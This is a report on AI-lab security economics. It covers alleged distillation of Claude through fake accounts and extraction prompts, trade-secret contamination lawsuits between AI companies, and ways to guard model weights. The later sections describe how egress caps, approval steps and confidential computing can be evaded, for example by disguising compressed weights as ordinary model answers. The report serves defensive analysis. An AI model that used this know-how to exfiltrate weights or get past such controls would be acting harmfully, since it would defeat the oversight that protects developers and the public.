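The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports that the traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

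According to Infobae, Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then trained Alibaba's Qwen models on the results. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers without saying that Claude wrote them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports an allegation that SenseTime used Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

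Distillation can begin soon after a new product is released. Anthropic observed that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Defences may slow it. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found it too well defended and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

The accusations come from companies with a stake in the matter, and Anthropic used its February account to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The US agencies' advisory supports the general picture. It names six companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list, and describes distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. But some of its details are doubtful. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic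 did not release that model until September 2025.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much the distillers gained. The agencies report significantly shorter development times and lower costs but give no figures. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that the company could not quantify them precisely. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the gains, because one exchange may be a short answer and another a long programming task.

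Distillation reduces the additional loss from theft. If, hypothetically, a rival can already get 60 percent of a model's commercial benefit by distilling it, stealing the weights brings the rival only the other 40 percent. Distillation does not directly reveal the training method, but it can still reduce what the method earns, because a rival that copies the model's abilities has less need of the method.

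A company cannot count on recovering its losses from distillation in court, because the law is unsettled. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice is unclear. Anthropic alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, but these are contractual claims and do not by themselves show that anyone took a trade secret. A developer could argue that using fake accounts is misrepresentation, which US trade secret law treats as an improper way to obtain a secret. The distiller could reply that the developer sells the answers to the public and that the law permits reverse engineering. Developers are also in an awkward position because, as Computer Weekly notes, they are widely accused of training on data taken without permission.

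### The cost of losing the example lab's method

The example lab's secret method brings in an extra $100 million a month for as long as no rival has it. Rivals take six months on average to find it by themselves, and a thief needs two months to put it to use. All of these figures are invented.

The calculation assumes that rivals' chance of finding the method in the next month stays the same however long they have been searching. The chance that the method is still exclusive after t months is then e^(−t/6), where e is about 2.718. That is 72 percent after two months, 37 percent after six and 14 percent after a year.

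The loss from a leak follows in four steps:

1. Without a leak, the lab can expect six more months of exclusive use, worth 6 × $100 million = $600 million.
2. In the first two months after a leak the thief cannot yet use the method, so the lab loses nothing.
3. By the end of those two months there is a 28 percent chance that a rival has found the method anyway, in which case the theft makes no difference. The chance that the lab still has something to lose is e^(−2/6), or about 72 percent.
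4. If the method is still exclusive at that point, the lab could have expected another six months of income, because at a constant rate the time already passed does not shorten the time to come. The thief therefore destroys $600 million of expected income.

The expected loss given a leak is 600 × e^(−2/6), or about $430 million. The remaining $170 million is income the lab can expect to earn before the thief is ready.

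Changing only the shelf life gives very different results:

| Average time until rivals find the method (invented) | Expected income without a leak | Chance it is still exclusive when the thief is ready | Expected loss given a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100 million | 14% | $14 million |
| 3 months | $300 million | 51% | $154 million |
| 6 months | $600 million | 72% | $430 million |
| 12 months | $1.2 billion | 85% | $1.02 billion |
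| 24 months | $2.4 billion | 92% | $2.21 billion |

The loss from a leak grows faster than the method's shelf life. Doubling the shelf life from six months to twelve multiplies the loss by about 2.4, because the lab has more income at stake and rivals are less likely to find the method before the thief can use it. If rivals will probably find a method within a month, a leak usually causes little loss, because the thief can't use the method before they find it.

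The thief's abilities have a similarly large effect on the cost. If the method has a six-month shelf life, a thief who can use it immediately costs the lab $600 million, one who needs six months costs $221 million, and one who needs a year costs $81 million. A thief who can never use the method, sell it or pass it on costs the lab nothing.

The $430 million estimate is also based on the assumption that a single thief would end all of the extra income. If the thief were a small competitor that took only a quarter of that income, the loss would be about $107 million. Discounting matters much less over such a short period. At 10 percent a year, it would lower the $430 million to about $403 million.

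The constant rate is harder to defend, especially for an older secret. Suppose instead that rivals are certain to find the method exactly six months after the lab does. A leak on the first day then costs $400 million, close to the original result, because the lab loses its last four months of exclusive income. But a leak after four months costs nothing, because the thief and the other rivals are ready at the same time. The constant-rate formula still gives $430 million. Real discoveries probably fall between the two cases. The chance of discovery is likely to rise as research builds up. If it does, the formula overstates the loss for a method the lab has already used for a while.

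The figure also applies only to a leak while the method is still exclusive. To combine it with a yearly leak probability, the example lab has to assume that it replaces each method as rivals catch up, so it always has one of similar value to lose.

### The cost of losing the weights, and harm to others

The example assumes that the lab would lose $2 billion in income if someone stole its weights. This figure, also invented, allows for the model's age and for what rivals could achieve by distillation, and is not based on the cost of training. A real company would have to estimate how many customers a thief could serve, at what price, and for how long before a newer model replaced the stolen one.

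Both of the lab's figures cover only its own loss, but a leak may also harm people outside the company. Anthropic argued in February that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against developing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and that the danger grows if the distiller releases the model for anyone to download. The same concern applies to stolen weights, because a thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

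Stolen methods can also cause such harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after a model's main training, because they are fairly cheap to use and could let a small team strengthen a model that is already public. But they stress that a method's spread does not always harm society. A technique that improves medical reasoning has very different consequences from one that makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, and experts disagree about whether the spread of general improvements does more good than harm.

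The company's loss from a leak is a poor measure of society's loss. If a rival steals a method and uses it to offer cheaper models, the owner loses income, but part of that money goes to the rival and part stays with customers who pay less. Society may still lose later if developers invest less in research because they expect others to steal the results. Some harm to outsiders may also hurt the company through lawsuits, lost customers or stricter regulation, and the company's estimate should include those losses.

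*AI Security Priorities* calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies for this purpose sixth in importance among its priorities. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a security firm that could profit from such spending, but the gap between a company's losses and the public's does not depend on their judgement. If a foreign military took the example lab's weights for cyberattacks and never sold access to the model, the lab might keep nearly all its customers and lose far less than the invented $2 billion, while the victims of the attacks bore most of the damage.

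## Contamination by other companies' secrets

AI companies are especially exposed to contamination because they hire so many employees from one another. Many are based in California, where state law voids clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor, so trade secret law is one of the few tools employers have left. US companies filed 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, a record and about 20 percent more than in 2024, according to a legal article on Mondaq that compares two recent lawsuits.

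### How another company's secret gets in

The most obvious way for another company's secrets to get in is through a new employee's files. WIPO gives the example of a product designer who uploads a former employer's documents to the new employer's data system and uses them to develop a product. The former employer may then sue both the designer and the new employer. At an AI company, an engineer might copy a training script from a previous job into the shared code to save time. Colleagues then build on the script, and after a few months nobody can easily tell which parts of the code depend on it.

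New employees also bring what they remember, and the law on this is less clear because people may take their general skill and experience to a new job. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a California appeals court sided with Apple, which had hired a start-up's employees. As the Mondaq comparison explains, hiring someone who still knows a competitor's business is misappropriation only if someone also acts wrongfully. The distinction is hard to apply to AI research, because someone who spent a year learning that a training technique fails will not try it again at the next company, even if the old employer regards that failure as a secret.

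A job interview can expose a company to a rival's secrets even if it doesn't hire the candidate. Candidates often still work for the rival and want to impress, so they may reveal confidential details when asked how a recent model was trained.

Contamination can also follow a failed deal. A company that considers buying or licensing a rival's technology usually examines it under a confidentiality agreement. If the talks collapse and the company later launches something similar, it may have to show that it did the work independently. WIPO says much preventable litigation arises because managers give too little attention to the terms of these agreements.

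Suppliers can also bring in other companies' secrets. A contractor or data-labelling firm that works for several AI companies may reuse for one client what it learned from another. Public code repositories may also contain secrets that a contributor had no right to publish. A company that uses such code in good faith is in a fairly strong position, since US law generally holds it liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from a wrongful source. That protection weakens once the secret's owner writes to the company to complain.

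### What a claim can cost

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US court can make the recipient of a misappropriated secret pay for the owner's losses and for any further gains the recipient made from it, or order a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. It can also issue an injunction, an order to stop using the secret. For an AI company, the injunction may be the most expensive part, because engineers cannot remove a stolen training method from a model already trained with it and may have to train the model again.

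Deliberate theft is also a crime. An individual can face up to ten years in prison, and a company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the stolen secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. A company that received a secret unknowingly is unlikely to be prosecuted, although an investigation would still take up its managers' time.

Even a successful defence costs money. OpenAI asked a court for $1,041,859.90 in lawyers' fees after it defeated a lawsuit from xAI before the main exchange of evidence began. According to the Mondaq comparison, OpenAI described this as a conservative part of its spending. The sum left out the fees of several of its lawyers and the whole investigation before the lawsuit. Some partners charged up to $1,573 an hour.

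Waymo's suit against Uber, the best-known older case, shows how large the other costs can be. Waymo, the self-driving car company that began at Google, sued in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up, which Uber then bought. A judge barred him from Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue, and Uber dismissed him. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so no jury decided whether Uber had used the files. Uber gave Waymo about $245 million in Uber shares and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, then a presidential pardon.

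### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. According to Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted*, it alleged that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. It also alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material with them.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to rewrite it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her conclusion that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but instead to eight people who left xAI at around the same time.

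The new version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had disclosed techniques used in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training its Grok 4 model, and that OpenAI wanted them because it was lagging in those areas. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI secrets, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports.

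Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026. She dismissed it with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claim again, because she thought continuing would be "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). At this stage a judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a valid claim, so her ruling does not establish whether Li took anything or what he showed OpenAI.

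xAI argued that OpenAI had induced Li to give up secrets by asking about his work. The complaint failed partly because Lin considered such questions a routine part of hiring. Employers could otherwise face a lawsuit whenever they asked about a candidate's past.

xAI also had to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing a rival's secrets. Its argument depended on a slide marked "confidential". OpenAI's engineers would have had to see or hear the word, take it to mean that the contents were confidential to xAI and not that the recruitment talks were private, and then realise that the contents were a trade secret and not merely sensitive. As the Mondaq comparison explains, each of these steps had an innocent explanation, and xAI offered no facts to rule it out.

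The third reason matters most for other AI companies. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and xAI alleged only that OpenAI received what Li presented. Lin held that acquiring a secret takes active conduct, such as asking for it or breaking in to get it, and that passively receiving it from a candidate who volunteers it is not enough. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* reports that she had earlier warned that xAI's theory came within "a hair's breadth" of punishing mere possession.

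The ruling gives employers limited protection. If an engineer hears a rival's method in an interview, realises it is a trade secret and then trains a model with it, the company has used the secret, even if it first heard it innocently. The decision also comes from a single trial judge, and xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

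OpenAI asked for its legal fees the same day, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. It said it had written to xAI before the lawsuit to ask for any factual basis, and that xAI sued instead of answering. *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid* (Clough, 2026) reports that xAI replied that it had evidence of former employees taking confidential information. The judge refused the request on 30 September, so OpenAI had to pay its own lawyers even though it had won. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that she found the allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious".

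### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's defeat. The case concerns consumer devices, not models, but it is the fullest public account of what one company says happened when an AI company hired many of its staff. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but using confidential documents they took would be a problem.

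Apple (2026) made these main allegations in its complaint:

- Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left for OpenAI in January 2026, kept a work laptop and found that a flaw in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. While working for OpenAI he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages.
- Tang Tan, a former Apple vice-president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, used Apple's internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products. He told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell".
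- Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document about its security checks on departing staff before those recruits handed in their notice.
- OpenAI, or the hardware start-up it had bought, got one of Apple's suppliers to apply a secret metal-finishing technique by leading it to believe that Apple had agreed.

xAI's complaint lacked allegations like these. According to the Mondaq comparison, entering a network without permission is active acquisition, asking for parts goes well beyond a routine interview question, and the document on departures would be evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew.

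OpenAI denies stealing anything. Its *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), published on 3 August, says that Apple employees asked Liu to help them find information after he left, and that former Apple staff often keep access to files because Apple fails to cut it off. It also says Tan always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. OpenAI also disputed Apple's claim that it had ignored a warning in February, and published emails in which Apple's outside lawyer admitted confusing two people with similar names.

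The messages OpenAI published show that former colleagues asked Liu technical questions for weeks after he left, and that he answered them. The messages do not explain the downloads that Apple alleges, but they do show how an ordinary favour can cause contamination. In March, one person at Apple called the conversation "highly irregular" and asked to leave it.

On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over material from its interviews with former Apple employees, including interview guides, scripts and technical presentations. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports that he refused, for now, to give Apple early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Schliep's *Apple Gets Expedited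 OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (2026).

At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction. OpenAI then voluntarily promised not to use the secrets that Apple says its former employees took. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the judge can enforce the promise, and that OpenAI must also make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Davila called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets a "huge ask".

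Hours before that hearing, OpenAI accused a former employee, who had come from Apple and later returned there, of sending more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. It said the employee had also presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple answered that it has policies against using former employers' information and had found no evidence for the claim.

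OpenAI turned this accusation into formal counterclaims on 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI said the employee had been there for six months and may have joined to steal the documents. It also accused Apple of trying to "trap" its staff and of discouraging suppliers from working with OpenAI. Larson, in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*, reports OpenAI's allegation that pressure from Apple led one finishing supplier to move OpenAI's work to the night shift, which raised OpenAI's costs. Apple called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its lawsuit.

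Three days later Apple moved to expand its complaint. Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* reports that Apple now alleges the theft of at least 481 trade secrets and says Tan transferred tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer. Apple based the number on evidence that OpenAI has had to disclose. As of early December 2026, no court has found that either company stole anything. Davila's comment about an injunction was a preliminary view, and OpenAI's promise is not an admission.

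### Proving that a stolen method is inside a model

If xAI's lawsuit had survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. An article on Mondaq describes how owners usually prove use from outside the rival company. A court let Autodesk, which makes design software, pursue a claim against a rival whose product had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's. In another case, the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor had demonstrated advanced driving ability only ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide.

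A trained model offers few such clues. Its weights aren't labeled with the data, code or methods that produced them. Two companies can get the same test score with different methods, or develop the same method independently. Rapid progress is weak evidence of contamination because competitors in this field often catch up within months.

The Mondaq article is only partly right to attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that even developers do not fully understand how their models work. An investigator doesn't need to understand a model's inner workings to learn whether a company used a certain training method. The training code, the settings of each run and the records of experiments are usually far more informative, but they belong to the accused company, and the trade secret's owner normally sees them only in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. xAI did not reach discovery.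 It asked the court to pause the case for six months while it looked for evidence, and the court refused because a plaintiff must investigate before it sues.

Discovery may not establish whether a company used another's secrets. An engineer may have written new code from a remembered idea, leaving no copied file to find. Experts can also disagree about the history of a single document. According to Infobae, Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu had used a file containing Apple's secrets in March 2026, while OpenAI's expert disagreed.

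Damages depend on how much a method contributed, which is even harder to prove. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the method and compare the results, but for a leading model this could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Small test runs are cheaper, but a method's benefit can change with scale, so the two sides' experts could easily reach different figures.

A lawsuit is therefore unlikely to compensate the owner of a secret for a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that the example lab had a 10 percent chance of proving that a thief had used its method, and would then recover its whole expected loss of $430 million. The right to sue would be worth $43 million on average, before legal costs. The lab would do better to prevent the leak, and to keep records of who opens and copies its files, because evidence from its own systems may be all it has when it sues. Apple's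 first complaint relied heavily on messages left on its own laptops.

Opacity makes a claim against the company that receives a secret less likely to succeed, but it also makes it harder for an innocent company to clear itself. If a rival accuses the example lab of using a stolen method, the lab's best defence is a dated record of the experiments that led its own researchers to the idea. Keeping no such record saves some time each week, but the lab may later struggle to show that it found the method independently. If the owner does prove use, the lab may be unable to separate the stolen method from the rest of the model, so the court's order could affect the entire product.

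### Guards and what they cost

The cheapest safeguard is a rule for interviews. Advice published on Mondaq after Apple's lawsuit is to train hiring managers to tell candidates explicitly not to disclose or bring a former employer's material. The rule can still allow questions about past work, which Lin considered routine. Interviewers can ask about published research, set a test problem, or ask how a candidate would approach a new task. They lose some information, because a researcher's most impressive work is often secret. If the company is sued, it may have to produce its interview guides and scripts, as Davila ordered OpenAI to do. A guide that includes the rule would help the defence as much as one that asks for prototypes would hurt it.

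Many employers also have each new employee sign a declaration that they have returned their old employer's devices, kept no files and will not use its secrets. Signing takes minutes, reminds honest people to look through their old accounts, and supports the company's claim that it had no reason to suspect anything. It won't stop a determined thief, who can sign it anyway. It also won't help much if managers then ask the employee for those secrets.

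A device check goes further. Before a new employee gets access to its systems, the company has their personal laptop, phone and online storage searched for an old employer's files. Online storage matters because files can remain there without the owner's knowledge. Liu's messages show that his personal iCloud account was still connected at Apple for several days after he left. An outside specialist should do the search, since a member of the research team who opened the files would spread the contamination the check is meant to prevent. Anything found should go to a lawyer instead of being deleted, because deleting it can look like destroying evidence. The check also intrudes on privacy, and some candidates may prefer an employer that doesn't ask for it.

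Keeping a new employee off overlapping work protects the company against secrets the employee remembers as well as secrets in files. A researcher who developed a rival's reinforcement learning methods might spend the first six months on something else, by which time many of those methods will have lost their value. The company gives up a lot during those months, because it probably hired the researcher for that expertise. This precaution works best for the few people who know a rival's most valuable current secrets.

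If another company's secret has already entered the company, it can try clean-room development, in which a team that has never had access to the secret rebuilds the function. The technique became famous in the 1980s, when makers of IBM-compatible computers used it to write their own version of the software that starts a PC. One group studied IBM's code and wrote a description of what it did. A second group, which had not seen the code, wrote a new program from the description, and lawyers checked what passed between the two groups.

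A clean room works when the first group can describe what something does without revealing how it does it. Describing a training method may give away the secret. If the first group writes that the model should train on its hardest examples last, the second group has learned the method. If it writes only that training should need 10 percent less computing, the second group has an ordinary research problem with no guarantee of success, though it has still learned that a solution exists, which is useful. Clean rooms are therefore better suited to contaminated code, such as a data-processing tool, than to a contaminated idea.

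Each of these safeguards is incomplete, and a policy alone gives little protection against a lawsuit. OpenAI says its hardware chief told staff not to use other companies' secrets, and Apple says its policies also forbid this. Each has still accused the other of theft.

### What contamination costs the example lab

The example lab hires 200 people a year from rivals. One percent of them bring files from their old employer, and 10 percent of those cases lead to a claim that costs the lab $50 million. All of these figures are invented. The expected loss is:

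200 × 0.01 × 0.10 × $50 million = $10 million a year

That is $50,000 per hire. The $10 million is an average over many years. Each hire has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a claim, so with 200 hires the chance of at least one claim in a year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. The lab loses nothing in roughly four years out of five, which can make the guards look like a waste of money.

Checking a new employee's devices and accounts takes eight hours, which costs $4,000 at $500 an hour, or $800,000 for 200 people. The check saves money if it prevents more than 8 percent of cases, because 8 percent of $10 million is $800,000. The table compares it with other safeguards, counting only researchers' time.

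| Guard | Assumption (invented) | Yearly cost | Share of cases it must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Half an hour per hire | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| Device and account check | One day per hire | $800,000 | 8% |
| Clean-room rebuild | Ten researchers for six months, for each of two cases a year | $10 million | 100% |
| No overlapping work | Each hire is half as productive for six months | $50 million | Cannot break even |

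The declaration is worth having even if almost everyone who brings files signs it falsely. The check is probably worth having too, since it should catch many people who have forgotten what is in their online storage. Keeping every hire off overlapping work would cost $250,000 per person, five times the expected loss. Even if it worked perfectly, it would make sense only for someone with more than a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $50 million claim, which is five times the average chance.

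A lab that finds another company's files would have to remove them, even if a clean-room rebuild cost more than the expected claim. The expected cost of a claim is 10 percent of $50 million, or $5 million, which is about the cost of a rebuild before computing. But once the lab knows about the files, it can no longer say that it used them innocently. Continued use could turn an accident into wilful misappropriation, with higher damages and a risk of prosecution. After removing the files, the lab would decide whether to rebuild the function or do without it.

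The $50 million is the least certain figure, because claims vary enormously and a few large ones dominate the average. Suppose nine claims in ten ended early and cost $2 million each, somewhat more than the fees OpenAI asked for, and the tenth cost $245 million, as much as the Waymo settlement. The average would be about $26 million and the expected loss about $5.3 million a year. The device check would then have to prevent 15 percent of cases instead of 8.

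If one claim in 20 led to an order to stop using a model, and retraining cost the lab $800 million, about two months of its computing budget, the expected loss would rise from $10 million to $18 million a year. The check would then break even at just over 4 percent.

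## How companies guard model weights

To steal a model's weights over a network, a thief has to break into the company, reach a computer that can read the file, and send out a very large amount of data unnoticed. A company can put defenses at each stage. It needs several, because extra spending on one route, such as a better firewall, does not make up for a gap in another, such as a technician who can be bribed.

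### Central servers

The simplest protection is to keep the weights on a few servers and off laptops. RAND places this rule at Security Level 2 (SL2), along with strong encryption of the stored weights and a separate system that holds the keys. A stolen laptop then contains no weights, and the security team knows which machines to watch.

The rule fails if there is a forgotten copy elsewhere. Researchers sometimes copy a model to another server for an experiment, so RAND's SL2 also requires the company to block such copies or search for them regularly. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, said in her talk *Security* that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights in May 2025. She estimated that most leading companies were then between SL2 and SL3, though this was her own impression and the companies publish no such ratings.

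Weights can also leak through outsiders who have copies. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within days anyone could download them. RAND cites this leak, and a later one of a model from the French company Mistral, as examples of leaks that nobody could undo.

Central storage does not stop authorised employees from copying the weights. At security level 3 (SL3), RAND therefore recommends that even they work through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher could use it to query the model or train it further without direct access to the weights. This restriction most hinders researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need to examine the weights in ways that nobody can plan in advance.

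RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software for indirect access would narrow the disagreement, since fewer people would need direct access to the weights.

### Approval by a second person

Anthropic employees who want access to the company's model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025). The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

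Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights mainly stops a thief who has taken over one employee's account. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 2 percent chance of taking over any given account in a year. If the two accounts were independent, the chance of taking over both would be only 0.04 percent. In practice, one flaw in the login system could expose both accounts, and a thief with a single account could give the approver a plausible but false reason for the request. An approver who sees dozens of routine requests may also stop reading them carefully. Approval also doesn't cover software that already has permission to read the weights, such as the programs that answer customers.

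Waiting for approval affects the small group that works with the weights and the people who approve their requests. If a server fails at night, the engineer who could repair it may have to wait until a colleague wakes up and approves the request.

### Lists of permitted software

Anthropic introduced lists of permitted software on its employees' devices. A device runs only the programs on its list, whereas ordinary antivirus software blocks programs that it recognises as harmful. Together with monitoring software, these lists block simpler kinds of malware, such as a harmful program that an employee opens by mistake.

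Application allowlists let only approved programs run on a computer. They do not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program or misuses an approved tool that can itself run commands. The restriction affects researchers and engineers most because they write and install new programs all the time.

Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing the code that handles weights and security. Some changes need extra reviews. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder to submit code in someone else's name. To save time, Anthropic uses its Claude models to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. The company reports no significant loss of engineering speed but gives no measurements.

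### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic considers this the most unusual of its new security measures. The limit suits weights because the file is enormous, while most of what people need from a model, such as an answer or a test score, is small.

Suppose the example lab's weights fill 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), the size Dean assumed for a leading model. Sending them would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

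The delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it is finished. The table uses an invented figure of 2 percent for the daily chance that the lab's security team spots a theft in progress.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Chance that the thief finishes unnoticed | Time to send 1 kilobyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 99.6% | 8 microseconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 96% | 80 microseconds |
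| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 69% | 0.8 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 2.4% | 8 milliseconds |

Cutting the cap on outbound data from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second achieves almost nothing, because a thief could still copy the weights within two days. Most of the benefit comes from caps low enough to make the theft take months. Even then, the lab needs good monitoring, because the most capable state attackers on RAND's scale can spend years on one operation. No practical cap protects the lab's secret training method, because a description of it could fit in a kilobyte.

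A company can only set the cap on outgoing data so low, because the model's answers to customers leave through the same connection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that a company sizes its connection to the traffic it expects from customers. In the paper's lightest scenario, the average user receives ten 500-word pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes at six characters a word.

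With a hypothetical 10 million such users, the example lab would send out 300 gigabytes of text a day, or 28 megabits a second on average. The cap would have to be higher than that to cope with busy hours. In a week, the lab would send its customers more data than the weights contain. If each user also received one 1-megabyte picture a day, the total would be about 10 terabytes a day, five times the size of the weights.

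A cap on total outgoing traffic is weak protection for servers that deal with the public, because a thief could try to disguise the weights as ordinary answers. The lab can set a much lower cap on computers that only researchers use. It can also limit how much any one customer account receives, though a thief could open many accounts. Brown and colleagues point out that compression weakens every limit on outgoing data, because a smaller file takes less time to send.

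A company can also check outgoing answers for hidden data, and Brown and colleagues cite 2025 work by Rinberg and others on how to do this. A separate, trusted computer could, for instance, rerun some requests and flag any answer that the model was very unlikely to give. Rerunning 1 percent of requests would add about 1 percent to the computing needed to answer them. If a thief needed 1,000 altered answers, the chance that none would be rechecked is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. These calculations assume that a recheck always recognises an altered answer, which is difficult in practice because models choose their words partly at random.

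Egress limits were one of the subjects RAND's experts disputed most heatedly. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The answer probably depends on the product, because a company that sells text can operate under a far lower cap on outgoing data than one that sells video.

Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set even the first limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped its security team detect and respond to attacks. Its 2025 report does not give the actual cap.

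### Encrypted processing on the chip

A company can encrypt weights while it stores or sends them, but a chip needs them in readable form to run the model. With confidential computing, the weights reach the AI chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them and keeps the readable copy inside a protected area. The chip receives the key only after a cryptographic check that it is genuine and running approved software. A dishonest administrator at a cloud provider, or a hacker who controls the rest of the computer, should then see only encrypted data.

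In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a sensible next step, but the technology was not yet ready for everyday use. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's version controls who may read the chip's memory but does not encrypt its contents. Someone with physical access and the right equipment might still recover the weights. One unprotected machine in a group of servers also breaks the protection for the whole group.

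*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, lists further weaknesses. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, and the processor's maker does not promise that this area will withstand physical attacks. An attacker who controls the surrounding computer might also extract the weights by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone.

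This protection mostly affects customers, who wait longer for answers, and hardly changes how researchers work. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 10 to 20 percent extra delay. A company does not necessarily need 10 to 20 percent more chips as a result, since a server can work on many requests at once.

CloakLM, a program by Jain and colleagues, protects the readable copy of a model's weights in the chip's memory. The usual software stores weights in long, continuous blocks in a predictable order, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which part belongs where. CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters pieces of them across the memory. The serving software keeps track of where each piece is, so the model's answers do not change. CloakLM also fills the connection between the chip and the rest of the computer with dummy traffic, which slows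 anyone copying data through it.

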